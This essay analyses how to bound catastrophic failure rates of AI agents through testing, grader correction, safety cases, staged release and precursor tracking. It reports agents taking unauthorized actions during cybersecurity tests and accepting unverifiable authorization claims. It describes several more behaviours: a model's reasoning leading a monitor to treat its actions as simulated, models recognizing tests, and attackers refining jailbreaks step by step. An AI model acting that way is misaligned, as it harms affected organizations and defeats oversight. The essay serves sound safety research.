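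Isolating tests from the internet prevents accidents of this kind but doesn't show how a model would behave outside a test. A tester can estimate that by running several versions of the same task, varying whether the model sees evidence that the task is real or simulated and whether it has permission, and taking the highest failure rate. This rate is an upper bound if the model's beliefs in deployment match its beliefs in one of the versions.

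The tester can't be sure, however, that the model believed the evidence, and the effect can depend on the wording. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model that a scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the behavior it had shown in tests. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

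### Errors by the grader

If the true failure rate is p, the grader misses a fraction m of failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of safe runs, then

flagged rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the grader catches every failure but raises a false alarm on one safe run in 10,000. A million runs then produce about one real failure and 100 false alarms, so the flagged rate is roughly 100 times the true one. Testers can subtract the expected false alarms only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. An uncertainty of just 1% of that rate is as large as the true failure rate, and measuring it that precisely would take about 100 million runs known to be safe.

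If people review every flagged run and judge correctly, they remove the false alarms, but the missed failures still bias the estimate downward. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs hardly helps, because even if a sample of 10,000 contains no failures, there could still be three in every 10,000 unflagged runs.

A better way to check the grader is to plant known failures, for example 50 of them. If the grader catches them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5.8% of such failures, and can account for those misses by multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by about 1.06. If that upper bound also has 95% confidence, the two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. The correction applies only if real failures resemble the planted ones.

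The choice of grader can greatly change a test's results. Nayan and colleagues tested whether the framing of a request changed models' compliance, using 140 combinations of model and framing. They found 21 significant changes when a language model graded the responses, but only one when they used a keyword search on the same experiment.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead graders that read it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another of the incidents, the same monitor caught the misbehavior only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, but with more false alarms.

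Errors in searching the records also affect incident counts. The count of three incidents in 141,006 runs came from a review that overlooked another set of runs with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million records with an automatic filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected. It found no further cases as severe, but the filter or Claude may have missed some. TechSpot reports that the first three incidents spanned six runs, so counting affected runs instead of incidents doubles the original rate to about one in 23,500.

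Deployment simulation applies the same graders before and after release, so it doesn't correct for failures the graders miss. If a grader missed 90% of failures both times, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both were a tenth of the true rate.

### Attackers who search for failures

For attackers, whom an average failure rate leaves out, the relevant quantity is how much effort it takes to find an input that works.

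Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets 30 yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to claim to be an administrator and whether to split the request into parts. A random combination works about once in a billion attempts. But if the agent's answers show whether each change helped, the attacker can settle the choices one at a time and succeed after about 30 attempts. If they publish the successful input, others can use it without searching.

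Opus 4.7 is sensitive to permission, so an attacker might start by claiming to have it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more ready than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify.

Measuring this risk requires people or programs that search as attackers would. Anthropic ran a one-week public bug bounty for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. If 300 independent attackers of similar skill each tried for a week and all failed, the chance that another such attacker would succeed in a week would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a year, a better AI system, or an input somebody else has already found.

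Operators can make it harder for attackers to find inputs that cause catastrophic behavior by limiting the number of attempts, closing accounts after suspicious failures, and revealing less about why the agent refused. They can also block attacks quickly once they are known. Removing permissions from the agent helps more reliably, because it limits what a successful attack can do. Operators can bound the remaining risk only for attackers whose skills, access and time are specified.

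### When old evidence expires

A test result applies to one version of an agent and one mix of tasks. If only the mix changes, the old result can still give a bound on the new failure rate. If the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same and no kind becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the average failure rate can rise at most c-fold. For example, if coding tasks go from 10% to 30% of use and no other kind grows in share, an upper bound of one in a million becomes three in a million.

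This bound no longer holds when deployment includes new kinds of task, because the test didn't cover them. If an operator adds a payment tool and 1% of tasks use it, the old tests can't rule out that the agent fails in every one of those tasks. Until someone tests the tool, the operator must add at least a full percentage point to the bound, which makes it too loose to be useful for rare catastrophes.

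Old traffic is still useful for forecasting common misbehavior in chat. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Because WildChat is public, outside researchers can make rough forecasts without access to a company's records. But it can't represent agents whose tools didn't exist when the conversations took place.

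Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, and some failures appear only late in a run. Opus 4.7 spent more than 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, so a test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have missed the failure. Anthropic now plans tests that run for thousands of turns. Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more replies, but their main results come from ordinary chats.

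Changes to the software around a model can also affect how often it fails. Anthropic's system card reports that the safety instructions on its chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a test without those instructions measures a different system. Misbehavior typically varied more from week to week within the life of a single GPT-5 model than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions and changes in what users asked may each explain some of that variation.

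Developers can limit these errors by replaying the most recent traffic and testing each change to instructions or tools as a new version. Past updates give little reason to assume that an old bound holds for a new model. The rate of lies about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the measured rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although the latter increase is based on very few cases.

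## Deciding on release and checking the limit in use

Testing gives a developer bounds on some failure rates but leaves doubts that no test settles, such as whether the agent recognized the tests. To decide whether to release the agent, the developer can weigh both in a safety case, an explicit argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 and many other industries have followed, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

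For the fleet in the earlier example, the top claim would be that its agents cause at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet performs at most 100,000 high-stakes tasks a year | Access settings and logs | Dangerous access that nobody noticed |
| The agent attempts a catastrophic action in at most one in a million of them | Three million clean tests on replicas | The agent may behave differently in tests |
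| The safeguards miss at most one in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 planted attempts, all caught | Real attempts may not resemble the planted ones |

The three figures multiply to one in 10,000 per year. An argument also has to connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Three million clean tests are weak evidence about deployment unless the developer can explain why the test tasks resemble real ones. Feakins and colleagues fault one published template for skipping this step, because it goes straight from test results to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

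### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for advanced AI begin too late. Most start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because nobody has found anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one step in showing that they are safe. A proper safety case would therefore start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

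Their own example starts from the goal that an AI system doesn't lead to catastrophe. The two dangers it covers are a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims and one that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer has to show the steps it took during development, at release and afterwards.

The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, but a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to find out what it learned. Feakins and colleagues also offer no way to set or verify a probability. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they turn to ALARP to address this. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite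 benefit, so a developer following ALARP could never decline another safety measure and would still need a maximum acceptable probability.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection: safety cases are bad for clear thinking, and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to a document that starts from its conclusion.

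### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed published arguments of this kind. Its part on misalignment concerns models that use their access inside an organization to cause serious harm on purpose. Honest mistakes and careless code fall outside it, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deleted a database by accident. Anthropic makes eight claims:

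1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's checks.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular situations is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
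6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it for the kind in claim 3.
7. The company has considered enough routes to catastrophe.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody creates deliberately is low.

If these claims hold, the risk from the routes Anthropic studied would be "very low", but the company rated it "low" to allow for its uncertainty. It says it could be wrong, for example, if models recognize tests more often than it believes or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow. Claim 3 relies in part on how Anthropic trained the models, so it partly meets what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

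The argument depends heavily on the first claim. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. He also finds claim 6 weak, because misalignment that is both widespread and unknown has already escaped Anthropic's detection, so there is little reason to expect Anthropic to stop it. He objects to claim 7 because dealing with eight listed routes to catastrophe gives little assurance about unlisted ones.

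Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings while criticizing the reasoning behind them. METR (2026) reviewed the company's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic couldn't have had when it decided to release the model.

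Reviewers can check a report's reasoning by reading it, but they need access to the company to check the report's facts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's.

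### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even a careful safety case can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An analysis can only supply P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose it gives one in a billion, there is a 1% chance that it is flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were:

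P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the risk, while refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change it.

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were checked as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. These are loose comparisons, but serious analyses of catastrophic risk have also contained errors. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

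AI developers have made such errors too. Anthropic found that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its filters against biological weapons, on platforms that its February risk report had not considered. The Next Web reports that the company raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing filters had increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made other unknown problems seem more likely.

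Ord and colleagues answer two objections to the argument. The first is that uncertainty could equally mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. They reply that a risk estimated at one in a billion can't be much lower, so nearly any error that matters would mean the true risk is higher. The second is that every action has some unknown chance of causing disaster, so the argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. An AI agent with access to live systems has obvious ways to do harm, so its risks don't cancel out in this way.

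P(X | not A) is harder to estimate and is usually a guess. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be about one in 90 million. A flaw in an analysis also doesn't necessarily mean there is danger. In 1999, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their evidence included the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in that reasoning. Observers exist only on planets that survived, so they would see the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion.

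Test results can constrain the guess at an AI agent's failure rate, because they hold even if the developer's analysis of the agent's motives is wrong. Three million representative tests without a failure support an upper bound of one in a million on that rate, but they can't justify a much lower figure.

Adding an independent analysis can lower the second term in the example. Suppose the new analysis also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both analyses are flawed is one in 10,000, and the second term falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. If the new analysis is flawed in 10% of the cases where the first is, the term falls only to one in a million.

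Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments that it wouldn't create dangerous black holes, each needed only if the ones before it failed. Several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured those that cosmic rays produce. If they also lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

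Anthropic's eight claims offer less protection of this kind, since several rely on the first. Test results and permission settings would make a better pair, because an agent that behaves well only in tests still can't delete a database it has no way to reach. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team estimate the risk, another try to show that it is higher, and each criticize the other's work.

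### Letting use grow gradually

In a staged release, the developer expands use of an agent only as failure-free use accumulates. The developer might begin with internal testers, then admit a few customers, and finally open the agent to everyone. By the rule of three, the chance of a failure in the m tasks that follow n clean ones is at most about 3m/n when that ratio is small. To keep the chance below 1%, the next stage can contain at most n/300 tasks.

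Three million clean tests would therefore justify a first stage of 10,000 real tasks. If each later stage followed the same rule and lasted a week, the total number of clean tasks would take about four years to double. Doubling the total at every stage is far more permissive, because an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the bound would have a 95% chance of failing during the next stage. A developer with good evidence from before the test could use the conservative Bayesian method described earlier to go faster.

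Staging limits the number of catastrophes better than it limits the chance of having one. Suppose again that an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If the operator releases a flawed agent for a million tasks at once, it may cause hundreds of failures before anyone responds. If the first stage is limited to 1,000 tasks, the flawed agent will cause about one failure during that stage. But the operator discovers the flaw through that first failure, so the chance that the agent eventually causes a catastrophe is one in 1,000 with or without staging.

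The early stages of a release should be the ones in which a failure does the least damage. An operator could start with systems that have tested backups and add systems without backups only after the agent has run for a long time without a failure. Each stage has to last long enough for slow harm to appear. A cloud bill that arrives after six months would not show up in a two-week trial. Early customers may also be more careful than later ones, and attackers may wait until the agent has access worth stealing.

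### A test that can stop early

An operator watching a staged release wants to look at the results every day and act on them, which would spoil the error rate of a fixed-length test. A sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance so that the operator can look after every task. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, compares two possible failure rates: p₀, which would be acceptable, and p₁, which would not. After k failures in n tasks, the ratio of their likelihoods is

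Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an operator counts the dangerous commands that a permission check blocks. One in 10,000 tasks would be acceptable and one in 1,000 would not, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The rule is then:

- Stop and reject the agent if Λ reaches 19 (0.95/0.05).
- Stop and accept it if Λ falls to 1/19.
- Otherwise continue.

Each blocked command multiplies Λ by ten, and each clean task reduces it by about 0.09%. The rule therefore works out as follows:

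| Blocked commands so far | Reject if the latest came within | Accept if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,300 tasks |
| 1 | Never | 5,800 tasks |
| 2 | 1,800 tasks | 8,400 tasks |
| 3 | 4,400 tasks | 10,900 tasks |

An agent at the acceptable rate has a 72% chance of passing at the first opportunity. If the permission check blocks a command at task 2,000, the operator continues to task 5,800.

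This rule can't reject an agent before its second failure. That is tolerable when the failures are commands that a safeguard blocks, but if each failure permanently destroyed a customer's data, two customers would lose theirs before the test ended. Even a rule that stopped at the first failure would allow one catastrophe. If the limit is one in a million and the agent is ten times worse, it will complete about 100,000 tasks on average before causing it. A death or a leak of medical records can't serve as a signal to stop, because the limit was meant to prevent it. Sequential tests of catastrophic behavior therefore have to run on replicas or count events that an operator can tolerate several times.

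### Learning from precursors

Precursors are less severe events that share causes with the catastrophe. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island, where nobody had warned the operators about what had happened in Ohio.

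The NRC set up a program after the accident to analyze such events systematically. For each one, analysts take a model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed as unavailable, and recalculate the probability of core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities gives a rough estimate of how often core damage should occur:

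expected catastrophes = Σ P(catastrophe | precursor)

Twenty precursors in 100 reactor-years, each with a one-in-10,000 probability of leading to core damage, would suggest one accident in 50,000 reactor-years.

An operator of agents can do the same with blocked attempts. If the fleet's safeguards block 50 attempts to destroy production data in a year, and they miss one attempt in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.05 a year, which is 500 times the fleet's limit. The operator learns this without losing any data. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for risk estimates that also predict smaller, more common accidents, in which people compare those predictions with what happens.

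Recent incidents with Claude models show that precursors are useful but hard to act on. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but it did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. That summer it disclosed the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that it had described both tendencies in earlier documents. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of the UK institute's separate test.

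None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute the April judgment. But they show that recording precursors achieves little unless the developer has decided beforehand how many will trigger a restriction. The nine runs put the rate in that test between about 10% and 36%, with 95% confidence. To convert that rate into a risk of catastrophe, the developer would need to know the probability that such an action leads to one, and nobody has a model of an agent comparable to an engineer's model of a reactor.

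Some failures also have no precursors, like the cleanup script that deletes everything when one setting is blank. An agent that hides its attempts would produce fewer visible precursors as it became more dangerous. A developer who trains a model not to produce the recorded precursors may remove the warning without removing the cause. Monitoring works best if the developer keeps some kinds of precursor out of training and uses them only to measure the risk.

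### When nobody can verify the limit

Suppose the evidence supports an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the probability of catastrophic behavior, but the limit is one in a million. The most cautious response is not to deploy the agent. The strongest argument for this is that the developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a catastrophe, so it should bear the burden of proof. Also, the limit wouldn't constrain developers if they could waive it whenever it was hard to verify.

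The main argument against holding back alone is that less careful competitors will continue. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company at the frontier can raise industry standards far more effectively. He defends dropping Anthropic's earlier commitment to stop unilaterally, saying this was necessary for flexibility. These arguments are a reason to accept more risk openly, but they don't show that the risk is within the limit.

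A company may still use a model that it doesn't release. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release one of its most capable models. The company uses it internally, where an agent may have access to training systems and safety research that no customer could give it.

Restricting permissions is the strongest option for harms that require a particular kind of access, because an operator can confirm the restriction without predicting the agent's behavior and the restriction holds even if an attacker controls the agent. It is weaker against harms that an agent can cause with words, such as persuading an administrator to run a destructive command. It also prevents the agent from doing the tasks people wanted the access for.

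Others would rely on a qualitative argument. Decisions can't always wait for statistics, and refusing to release a useful system withholds its benefits. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the paper uses this to argue for taking warnings about AI seriously, and the reasoning supports caution better than it supports release. If experts judge that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, that is reason enough to stop. But they can't show that the chance is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, since nobody has the experience to tell those two apart.

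Mathematical guarantees are the only option that could in principle support limits far below what testing can verify. A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, including those an attacker would choose, so it doesn't depend on a reference distribution or on whether the model recognizes a test. But it doesn't cover harms that its specification leaves out, and Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, as they already do with more modest software. Developers can aim for a narrower proof, such as one showing that a permission check written as ordinary software never passes a command to delete production data. That proof would hold whatever the model did.

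These options work well together if the operator keeps the yearly limit fixed and adjusts the amount of use. With a bound of one failure in 10,000 high-stakes tasks and safeguards that miss one attempt in 1,000, the fleet could stay within one catastrophe in 10,000 years by performing 1,000 high-stakes tasks a year instead of 100,000. If a further 1% of the agent's failures defeated the safeguards, the fleet could perform only about 90 a year. The operator could allow more high-stakes tasks as the evidence improved, but until then would have to keep the remaining tasks away from dangerous access.
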